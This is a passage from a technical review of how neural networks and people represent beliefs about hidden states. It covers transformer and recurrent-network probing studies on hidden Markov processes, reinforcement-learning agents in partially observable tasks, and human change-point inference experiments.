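The term in brackets is how much the symbol at position s would change the probability of the present state if it were the only symbol the network had seen. In Mess3, this change shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x for each step further back the symbol is, because the process may have changed state since. With x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, so a symbol ten steps back has about 0.25% of the influence of the latest one.

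The table compares this sum with the exact filter after a run of As, with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6.

| Number of As | Exact probability of the A state | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The sum is too high because each correction leaves out the evidence from the other symbols. With more informative symbols, the sum may not be a valid probability. For example, if x is 0.05 and α is 0.85, two As give 1.29.

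Piotrowski and colleagues trained single-layer transformers and examined them between attention and the feed-forward step. The attention paid to a token n steps back was close to proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ and hardly depended on which token it was. The activations there formed a fractal that matched the formula closely for α between 0.2 and 0.6, and less closely outside that range. The feed-forward step then stretched and compressed this fractal into one that closely matched the exact beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues did not fully work out how it does this.

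The theory also predicts that when x is above 1/3, making 1 − 3x negative, a symbol's influence alternates between positive and negative as the symbol gets older. A single set of attention weights (a "head") cannot produce this pattern, because the weights can't be negative. Transformers with one head performed worse on these processes. Adding a second head solved the problem, with one head supplying the positive terms and the other the negative ones.

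These networks end up with nearly the right posterior without running the filter step by step. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only so many operations in sequence, however wide it is. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes how to combine t filter updates in a tree, so that the number of layers needed grows only like log t. But *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) gives a theorem that models of bounded depth can't approximate many HMMs. On a long enough sequence, exact filtering could therefore be too much for a transformer even when the HMM is small and an ordinary program could run the filter easily. Mess3 doesn't test this limit, because its old symbols soon have little effect on the posterior.

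### Tracking several hidden processes

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent hidden processes into one sequence. Three were versions of Mess3. No HMM with finitely many states can generate the other two, although two numbers are enough to track each exactly. Each token encoded the outputs of all five processes, which gave 432 possible tokens. The network had to learn the tokens' structure from the sequences alone.

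A representation that can express every possible correlation between the five processes needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each process need only 5 × 2 = 10 in total. Because the processes are independent and each token reveals all five outputs, the separate beliefs lose no information, just as one probability per rock is enough in RockSample.

To find out which form the network used, Shai and colleagues counted how many independent directions accounted for 95% of the variation in its activations. The number fell from about 100 before training and settled at 11, whereas joint beliefs would have needed 135. The five beliefs also lay in nearly perpendicular directions. Results were similar for networks with 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint form, and for networks trained on a chain of processes in which each one's behavior depended on the outputs of those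 before it.

These networks still represented the posterior, though they did not list the probability of every combination. In this task, ten numbers can describe the posterior exactly.

Shai and colleagues then made the separate form inexact by replacing some tokens with random ones, which creates correlations. Suppose a token reports two hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, but a random token replaces it half the time. After the token "11", each bit is 1 with probability 0.75. If the bits are treated as independent, the probability that both are 1 is 0.56, but the exact probability is 0.625, because a token that wasn't replaced reports both bits correctly.

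The experiments used networks trained with no noise and with 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of the tokens replaced. At every level, the activations first collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With noise of up to 5%, the activations stayed close to the noiseless result. From 10% upward, the networks gradually used more dimensions, which let them predict better. Even at 50%, the spread of variation across dimensions ended up closer to the separate form than to the joint one.

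In the early phase, the networks resemble Boyen and Koller's product-form filter, which discards correlations after every update. Shai and colleagues interpret this phase as a built-in preference for separate beliefs. Another possible explanation is that the networks learn separate beliefs first because these reduce prediction error fastest, and learn the correlations later because they reduce it less. A count based on 95% of the variation can also miss correlations stored in the remaining 5%.

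Recurrent networks gave less clear-cut results. A recurrent network carries a fixed-size list of numbers from one token to the next, so unlike a transformer it can't look back at earlier tokens. In a simple recurrent network of width 32, ten directions again accounted for about 95% of the variation, but at width 64 it took about 16. LSTMs, a more elaborate type of recurrent network, spread the variation over more directions even at width 32. A simple network of width 256 was wide enough to hold the joint form, but its representation was still closer to the separate one. In every case, Shai and colleagues could recover all five beliefs with a linear map.

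### Changing one belief inside a network

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to agents that interact. In the simplest case, each of two simulated agents takes the other's output as its next input. An observer who sees both outputs can keep a separate exact belief about each agent, because the agents influence each other only through those outputs. A linear map recovered both beliefs from the activations of a transformer trained to predict the outputs, with an R² of at least 0.992.

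Ehrlich and colleagues then tested whether the network used these beliefs. They edited the activations to replace its belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence, leaving its belief about the other agent unchanged. If the network uses the two beliefs separately, its next prediction should match what Bayes' rule gives for the edited pair. The edits closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and this target. Editing the belief partway gave intermediate predictions, also close to those of Bayes' rule.

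Editing the activations by running the decoding map backward did not work well, so they fitted a second map from beliefs to activations. They explain that decoding maps sometimes pick up directions that correlate with the belief but have little effect on the output. So a belief can be easy to decode from a part of the activations that the network hardly uses.

Ehrlich and colleagues made their edits after the last layer and at the last position, where the only remaining step is to turn activations into a prediction. These edits show that this step depends on the beliefs in the right way, but not that the network uses its belief at one position to compute its belief at the next.

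The method also failed for some processes. When one of the agents was based on the two-state process in which the belief depends only on the number of zeros since the last 1, the edits closed between 69% and 90% of the gap between the prediction and its target in three cases. In the fourth case, for reasons Ehrlich and colleagues don't know, the edits left the prediction 41% farther from the target than no edit would have.

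With more agents, representing each belief separately takes far fewer dimensions than representing them jointly. In a game of "telephone", where each agent passes its output to the next in a circle, the joint belief state for five agents has 9⁵ = 59,049 entries, while separate beliefs need 40 dimensions. For three to five agents, the number of dimensions the networks used was within one of the number needed for separate exact beliefs.

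Keeping a separate belief about each agent is no longer exact if the observer can't see one agent's output. Ehrlich and colleagues built a pair of five-state agents for which representing the exact beliefs takes 8 directions when both outputs are visible and about 22 when one is hidden. They trained 15 transformers on five versions of this pair, and all of them predicted almost optimally. Those that received both outputs used 16 directions on average, while those that received only one used 27 or 28. The difference had the same sign in all ten comparisons, though it disappeared when the researchers counted the directions needed to explain 80% of the variation instead of 95%. So these networks did not keep the compact form when it would have made their predictions worse. However, exact filtering took little computation here, since the joint belief state had only 75 entries.

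### Why a good fit can mislead

An R² near 1 is less impressive if an untrained network already comes close. When Ehrlich and colleagues swapped the roles of their two agents, a linear map recovered both beliefs with an R² of at least 0.83 before any training. This may be because, under Piotrowski and colleagues' formula, a sum with one term for each recent symbol is often near the exact belief, and even random weights pass on information about recent symbols. Training raised R² to at least 0.998, removing most of the remaining error.

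A better comparison is with a predictor that remembers only the last few symbols. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), which studies language models that read an HMM's output in their prompt, uses such predictors as its baseline for both predictions and activations. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text closer to ordinary language. One model wrote text while a hidden variable with eight states steered it, and a second model learned from that text. The second model's activations contained a noisier version of the beliefs of an ideal observer that knew how the steering worked. One control model guessed the current state better than chance even though the observer's beliefs fitted its activations poorly, so a model can carry information about the state without tracking the posterior.

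Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, make a more basic objection. A powerful enough decoder could recover the posterior even from a network that merely copied its inputs, because the inputs determine the posterior. In the terms used here, that network's posterior would be implicit. Kalburge and Lengyel therefore also test whether the inputs can still be decoded. A network that has really replaced its inputs with the posterior should have lost the input details that don't affect the posterior.

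In one task, Kalburge and Lengyel trained recurrent networks with 13 units to estimate a drifting quantity from 40 noisy measurements, with the noise level changing between trials. When the noise level is known, the standard exact method is the Kalman filter, which updates only a mean and a variance. There were five possible noise levels, so an exact solution can run five Kalman filters in parallel. They compared the networks with a "copycat" that only stored the latest measurements.

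The networks estimated the quantity accurately, but the posterior was harder to decode from them than from the copycat, and it became harder to decode as training went on. The networks also kept more information about old measurements than the exact filter would. Networks with only five units showed the same pattern.

The exact filter needs very little computation here, so the difficulty of exact filtering can't explain this result. The training objective is a likelier explanation. Kalburge and Lengyel rewarded the networks for a single best estimate, which depends only on the posterior's mean. The Mess3 networks had to output probabilities, and they scored better when those probabilities were more accurate. An operator with one fixed threshold differs from a bettor who faces many different odds in the same way.

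Limited memory can also lead a network to represent something other than a posterior over hidden states. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on sequences that can be described more compactly with the mathematics of quantum theory than with an HMM. Transformers and LSTMs both represented the states of the more compact description instead of classical posteriors. These states still suffice to predict the rest of the sequence, but their entries are not probabilities of hidden states.

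### Agents trained by reward

The networks described so far only predict or estimate. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) used Q-learning to train recurrent networks to act in POMDPs, without giving them the model or the beliefs. In one group of tasks, the agent sees a signal at the start of a corridor and has to remember which way to turn at the end. In another, it crosses a mountain landscape with only noisy information about its position.

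The mutual information between the network's memory and the exact or estimated belief (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) rose during training. Networks that reached higher values also tended to earn more reward. When the environment included variables irrelevant to the reward, the memory's information about those variables fell. This fits the theorems in which an agent has to keep only the distinctions that its task rewards.

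However, mutual information doesn't measure how easily the belief can be read from the network. A complete record of the history would score as high as the belief itself. The results therefore show that the networks kept information relevant to the posterior, but not that they represented the posterior explicitly.

Lambrechts and colleagues call the exact update in the mountain task intractable because position is continuous, and they used particle filters to estimate the belief. This difficulty is different from the one in the hardness proofs. A particle filter can work well when the hidden state consists of only a few numbers, even if no simple formula gives the exact posterior.

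In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (2023), Hennig and colleagues trained recurrent networks to predict upcoming reward in simulated versions of tasks that neuroscientists had used to study dopamine. The networks received no information about the hidden states, but their activity came to resemble the beliefs of an ideal observer. These tasks also had small models, and exact filtering in them took little computation.

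### The missing test

In all of these experiments, exact filtering takes little computation compared with what the network already does. In the noisy version of the five-process task, one exact update of the joint beliefs takes at most 243² = 59,049 multiplications. The transformer that learned the task does about 700,000 for every token it processes, so the amount of arithmetic would have done little to push it away from exact filtering.

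In the five-process task, separate beliefs reduce both the number of values to store and the size of each update. A network might learn them because they need less memory, because they need less computation, or just because they are easier to learn.

To isolate the effect of limited computation, researchers would have to train networks with ample memory on a process whose exact filter is believed to be intractable. A transformer suits this purpose because it can access all the earlier tokens. Researchers could vary its depth and width to change how much it can compute for each token.

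They would also need to know the right posterior, as they would with noisy parity. But if cryptographers are right, no network of practical size would learn to predict those readings better than chance, so there would be no successful agent to examine.

Matching radar blips to aircraft would be more informative, because good approximations exist. For twenty closely spaced aircraft, Ryser's formula takes about thirty times as many operations per scan as the transformer above does per token, but a researcher could still run it quickly and compare the network's activations with the exact pairing probabilities and with cruder estimates that treat each aircraft separately.

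A second set of scans would have the same number of aircraft and blips, but the aircraft would be far apart, so exact filtering would need much less computation. If the networks represented the exact probabilities for these scans and the cruder estimates for the crowded ones, and this difference were smaller in larger networks, that would be direct evidence that the amount of computation exact filtering needs pushes agents away from representing the posterior.

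Nobody seems to have published an experiment like this yet. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (Schwarcz, 2026) comes closest. In its task, several hidden variables jointly affect each observation, and the agent has to name the value of one of them. An exact observer tracks the joint posterior. A "naive" observer updates a separate belief about each variable, which takes less computation but is less accurate, and it sometimes becomes confident in a wrong answer.

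Schwarcz trained LSTMs to match the exact observer's belief about the target variable, and they became as accurate as that observer. Echo-state networks, in which the recurrent connections stay random and only the output layer is trained, reached only the naive observer's accuracy. The gap remained when both types had the same number of trainable parameters, but vanished when there was only one hidden variable. In a second experiment, a network trained on right-or-wrong feedback learned how the variables interact and could handle new combinations of them.

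In this task, unlike the original five-process task, the form that takes less computation is less accurate, and the fully trained networks did not end up using it. But the comparisons between networks involve at most three hidden variables, and Schwarcz can compute the joint posterior exactly at every step. With ten possible values each, three variables have only 1,000 combinations. To test whether networks fail to represent the exact posterior because it takes too much computation, an experiment would need far more combinations than the network could go through, with no shortcut available.

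## Experiments on people tracking a changing quantity

People can hold only a few things in mind at once, so a filter that would be easy for a neural network might be too hard for them. Psychologists have studied this with the change-point task. In a typical version, a computer draws random numbers around a hidden mean, which has a small chance of jumping to a new value at each step. Nobody tells the person when it jumps. After each number, the person estimates the current mean or predicts the next number.

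The difficulty is deciding how far back to look. Averaging many numbers reduces the noise while the mean stays the same, but after a jump the earlier numbers are useless for estimating the new mean.

### Why the exact filter keeps growing

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives an exact filter for this kind of process. For every possible time of the latest jump, the filter keeps a probability and a summary of the numbers since then, such as their average. When a new number arrives, it multiplies each probability by the chance that no jump has just occurred and by how well the matching summary predicted the number. It then adds the possibility that the mean has just jumped and rescales the probabilities so they add to 1.

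Suppose the numbers have a standard deviation of 10, the chance of a jump is 0.1 per step, and a new mean is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300. After a long stretch without a jump, the filter assigns almost all its probability to a mean of 100. Then a 125 appears, which would be unusual without a jump, but jumps are rare too. The table shows the filter's probabilities after the 125, and after two numbers that might follow it.

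| Latest jump | After 125 | After 125, then 127 | After 125, then 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 125 | 83% | 14% | 97% |
| With the 125 | 17% | 80% | 2% |
| With the last number | – | 6% | 1% |

The filter's estimate of the mean after the 125 is only 104. If a 127 follows, the estimate rises to 122, because the mean now seems to have jumped at the 125. The filter can make this correction only because it kept that possibility when it looked unlikely. Later observations could make a jump at any past step look likely, so an exact filter can never drop any of these possibilities.

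Twenty numbers allow more than a million patterns of jumps, but only the latest jump matters, which leaves 21 possibilities. Memory and work per step therefore grow in proportion to the number of observations. The averages since each possible jump are enough to recover every past number, so this filter stores at least as much as the raw history would. An agent with limited memory eventually has to give up the exact posterior.

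A computer can do this with very little work, since a thousand numbers take about half a million small updates. Exact inference in such environments is easy in the complexity theorist's sense, although *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, a review, calls it "intractable for most practical applications". The task tests what people do when a filter exceeds their working memory or mental arithmetic, not when a problem is NP-hard.

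Engineers have simple ways to limit the growth. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the longest candidate times since the latest jump when their total probability is below a threshold such as 1 in 10,000. The average work per step is then roughly proportional to the usual time between jumps, though the worst case still grows. *Bagel* (2026) instead merges neighboring jump times and gives them a shared belief about the quantity's current value. Both methods still keep an explicit, though approximate, posterior.

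### A few learning rules side by side

*A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2013) proposed a much less demanding method built from delta rules. A delta rule moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward each new number. This fraction is the learning rate.

No single learning rate works well all the time. In one of their examples, a stock's average price jumps from $10 to $20, with daily noise of about $1. Without the noise, a rule with a learning rate of 0.2 reaches only $16.70 after five days, while a rule with a rate of 0.8 reaches $18 after one day. But in quiet periods the fast rule is typically wrong by about $0.82, compared with $0.33 for the slow one.

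Wilson and colleagues therefore run a few delta rules at once, each with its own fixed learning rate, and take a weighted average of their estimates. The weights act as rough probabilities for how long ago the latest jump happened, because rules with high rates work best soon after a jump and those with low rates work best when there hasn't been one for a long time. The agent uses Bayes' rule to update the weights according to how well each delta rule predicted the latest number. It only has to remember one estimate and one weight per delta rule.

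In the original simulations by Wilson, Nassar and colleagues, a mixture of 18 rules had a mean squared error 18% higher than the exact filter's when the mean of the numbers jumped. The error was 11% higher when the outcomes were yes or no and their probability jumped, and 44% higher when the amount of noise jumped. They explain in *Correction* (2018) that the code contained a mistake, but that fixing it changed these simulations only slightly. The corrected results show a large improvement from one rule to two and only a small one from two to three.

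They also compared the models with data from 30 people who predicted the next number in a sequence between 0 and 300. The standard deviation was 5 or 10, and the chance of a jump was 0.1, except in the three steps after a jump, when it was zero. The model with three rules fitted people best in the 2013 paper, but the model with two rules did after the correction. The table gives the corrected averages. "Response noise" is the standard deviation of the random error each model needs to reproduce people's answers.

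| Model | Chance of a jump that fits people best | Response noise | Learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact filter | 0.50 | 13.4 | – |
| One rule with a changing rate | 0.45 | 8.4 | varies |
| One fixed rule | – | 8.7 | 0.88 |
| Two fixed rules | 0.36 | 7.4 | 0.92, 0.43 |
| Three fixed rules | 0.44 | 7.8 | 0.91, 0.46, 0.33 |

The exact filter fits people's predictions much worse than a single fixed rule that keeps no probabilities. Part of the misfit may have nothing to do with memory or computation, so it may be weaker evidence than it looks that people don't run the exact filter. To minimize squared error, an exact filter allows for a jump at the next step by moving its prediction toward the middle of the range. If the mean is 250 and the middle of the range is 150, it predicts 240 when the chance of a jump is 0.1 and 200 when the chance is 0.5. People overreact to new numbers as if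 jumps were common, but they may not shift their predictions toward the middle, as an exact filter that expected frequent jumps would.

A single rule whose learning rate rises after a surprise is also a close alternative to the two-rule model. It adapts to jumps without keeping separate estimates for different times since the last jump. Wilson and colleagues warned in 2013 that their experiment was not designed to distinguish the two explanations.

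### Remembering one possibility or four

*How relevant is the prior?* (Meijer, Barumerli and Baumgartner, 2025) tested memory more directly by reanalyzing an experiment with 29 people. Each person saw and heard a series of stimuli at points along a semicircle. At each step, the central location of the stimuli had a 15% chance of jumping. The series stopped without warning, and the person then pointed to where they expected the next stimulus to appear.

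Meijer and colleagues found that people didn't adjust for the chance that the quantity would jump next, and left this adjustment out of all 42 models they fitted. The models kept between one and four possibilities about when the latest jump occurred. To make room for a new possibility, they merged the two oldest, kept the more probable of the two, or kept the more recent of the two, depending on the model.

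Models that merged possibilities fitted people best. Models that averaged over the remaining possibilities did better than models that picked the most probable one. The number of possibilities a model kept in memory made almost no difference overall. Each memory size, from one to four, had an estimated probability between 24% and 26% of being the most common. Larger memories described six people better and the smallest described four better, with no clear difference for the rest.

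The models are hard to tell apart because they usually give nearly the same estimates. In the example where 127 follows 125, the exact filter estimates the mean at 122. An observer who had merged everything into a single bell curve after the 125 would estimate it at 117. Although the numbers in that example were chosen to bring out the difference, the 5-point gap is still smaller than the response noise in any of Wilson and colleagues' fits.

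Most people in this experiment also acted as if jumps were much more frequent than they were. In the low-noise condition, a one-possibility model with the true settings explained 36% of the variation in a typical person's errors, and fitting the settings to each person raised this to 45%. In the high-noise condition, the model with the true settings explained 53%, slightly less than the 57% explained by copying the last location.

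A mistaken belief about the environment can therefore look like a shortcut. If the exact filter were run with the wrong assumption that jumps happen half the time, its calculations would still be exact, but its estimate would rise to 116 after the 125, instead of 104.

### Samples in place of probabilities

People should give the same answer whenever they see the same sequence, even if their model is wrong, unless something in the process is random. In *Human Inference in Changing Environments With Temporal Structure*, Prat-Carrabin, Wilson and colleagues (2021) used the randomness in their subjects' answers as evidence about how people make inferences.

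Experimenters gave people a change-point task and varied the timing of the jumps. An exact filter takes this timing into account. If jumps come at fairly regular intervals, an unexpected number soon after a jump is probably noise, while the same number much later may well signal another jump. People adjusted to the timing broadly as Bayes' rule prescribes, but their answers differed from the exact posterior's. Their answers also varied, and the amount of variation depended on the timing of the jumps.

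Prat-Carrabin and colleagues compared a wide range of models. Sampling models, which represent the posterior by a modest number of random guesses and update them over time, like a particle filter with few particles, fit best. They fit better than models that added random errors only when the person responded. *Human inference in changing environments*, an earlier version of the paper, also concludes that the noise arises during inference.

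In the example, suppose a person's estimate after the 125 is the average of ten random draws from the exact posterior. The estimate will typically vary by about 3.3, because the mean has jumped in some draws and not in others. After a 101, the mean is still 100 in almost every draw, so the estimate varies by only about 0.3. Noise from an unsteady hand would be the same in both cases.

This is better evidence for an approximate posterior than a good fit to average responses, since it predicts when people will be erratic. The evidence still depends on which models the researchers compared. Someone who used a delta rule and made larger slips after larger surprises would also be most erratic after a 125, without sampling anything.

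People also differ in whether they learn the timing of changes. Marković, Reiter and Kiebel (2019, *Predicting change*) analysed data from a task in which the better option switches from time to time. Only about a quarter of participants seemed to have learned the timing of the switches and used it to anticipate them. Averaging over participants can therefore make it look as if everyone partly adapts to timing when only a minority adapts at all.

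### When a complicated strategy is worth the effort

If exact filtering takes effort, people should put in more effort when it improves their answers more. To work out when that happens, Tavoni, Doi and colleagues (2019), in *The complexity dividend*, ranked strategies by complexity. The simplest is to repeat the latest number. Slightly more complex strategies always give the long-run average, or blend it with the latest number. Next come a single delta rule and a "sliding window", which averages a fixed number of recent observations, and then weighted mixtures of delta rules or of sliding windows. The exact filter is the most complex.

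They measured complexity by counting the arithmetic and memory operations needed for each answer. The exact filter's complexity is infinite on this measure, because it keeps growing. They measured a strategy's inaccuracy by how far its mean squared error exceeded the exact filter's, as a fraction of the exact filter's error. Inaccuracy fell roughly as a power of complexity:

inaccuracy ≈ a / complexityᵇ

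The constants a and b depend on the noise and on how often the quantity jumps. If b were 1, doubling the complexity would reduce the excess error from 40% to 20%. Reducing it to 10% would take a second doubling, which adds twice as many operations as the first.

Simple strategies came within 10% of the exact filter's error under most conditions. With very little noise, the latest number is enough. With a lot of noise or very frequent jumps, the history contains little useful information, and the long-run average is hard to improve on. Mixtures were worthwhile mainly when jumps were rare and the noise was moderate. Most earlier experiments, including the one Wilson and colleagues analyzed, used conditions that favor complex strategies.

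Tavoni and colleagues then tested people under a wider range of conditions, with three levels of noise for a group of 82 and three jump frequencies for a group of 83. They used each person's estimates to calculate how far back that person seemed to look at different times after a jump. They called the longest of these spans the "working-memory load" and the variance of the spans "adaptivity".

As the theory predicted, adaptivity was highest with moderate noise and with rare jumps. Working-memory load was lowest with little noise and fell as jumps became more frequent. The differences between conditions were smaller than predicted.

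These results show that people changed how much history they used, but they don't identify which strategy people followed, because Tavoni and colleagues compared summary measures instead of fitting each strategy to each person's answers. Reviewers made the same objection to *Environmental dynamics shape human learning*, in which Foucault, Weber and Hunt argue that people learn appropriately both when a quantity jumps and when it drifts. Random errors are also a particular problem for a measure like adaptivity, because they make the measured spans vary more. A person who carelessly used one fixed span could therefore appear to be adapting.

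The theory also assumes that people use each strategy as well as it can be used. Eissa, Gold and colleagues (2022) question this in *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off*. A complex strategy should normally make people's answers less biased and more sensitive to chance, but the researchers argue that this pattern can reverse when people use strategies badly.

### Separating memory from computation

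All these experiments varied the noise or the jumps, or compared models of different sizes. This makes it hard to tell whether memory or computation limits people, because an agent that considers more possible jump times has to both store and update them. Tavoni and colleagues' measure of complexity adds memory and computation together.

A more informative experiment would vary memory demands and answering time independently. Some participants would see only the latest number, while others would see the whole sequence. In each group, some would have two seconds per answer and others twenty. If people fall short of the exact filter because they forget old numbers, displaying the sequence should bring their answers closer to the filter's even when they have little time. If they fall short because the calculation is too hard, the display should help only those with twenty seconds, and it might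 not help them either.

The display would have to be a list of numbers rather than a graph, because people can often spot a jump on a graph at a glance, without much calculation. Time pressure limits memory as well as computation, since people also use spare time to rehearse what they have seen. Having them remember an unrelated list would take up memory but also distract them from calculating.

The way people weight old numbers might provide another clue. A sliding window gives the last ten numbers equal weight, so a person using one has to remember which number to drop when a new one arrives. A delta rule gradually reduces the weight of old numbers and requires storing only the current estimate. Tavoni and colleagues predict that equal weighting is more useful when there is more noise. If people used gradually declining weights even when there was more noise, but switched to equal weights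 when they could see the sequence, limited memory would be the likely reason for the declining weights.

Different costs may also lead to different mistakes. *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* shows that if precise beliefs are costly, people should judge probabilities to be less extreme than they are. If believing that the world is unpredictable is costly, they should underestimate the chance of rare events. Researchers have observed both mistakes, in different kinds of decisions. A theory that predicted different mistakes from memory costs and computation costs could be tested without changing the task.

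People often do poorly when they have to combine new evidence with a complicated prior distribution, such as one with two peaks. They may have learned the distribution badly, or they may be unable to calculate with it. To separate these explanations, Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, showed participants the distribution on each trial, so that they didn't have to remember it. Participants' estimates were still less accurate than they could have been, but complicated shapes caused little extra trouble, which suggests that the usual difficulty lies in learning such distributions. Each trial was a separate problem with its own distribution, so participants never had to update a posterior and carry it forward.
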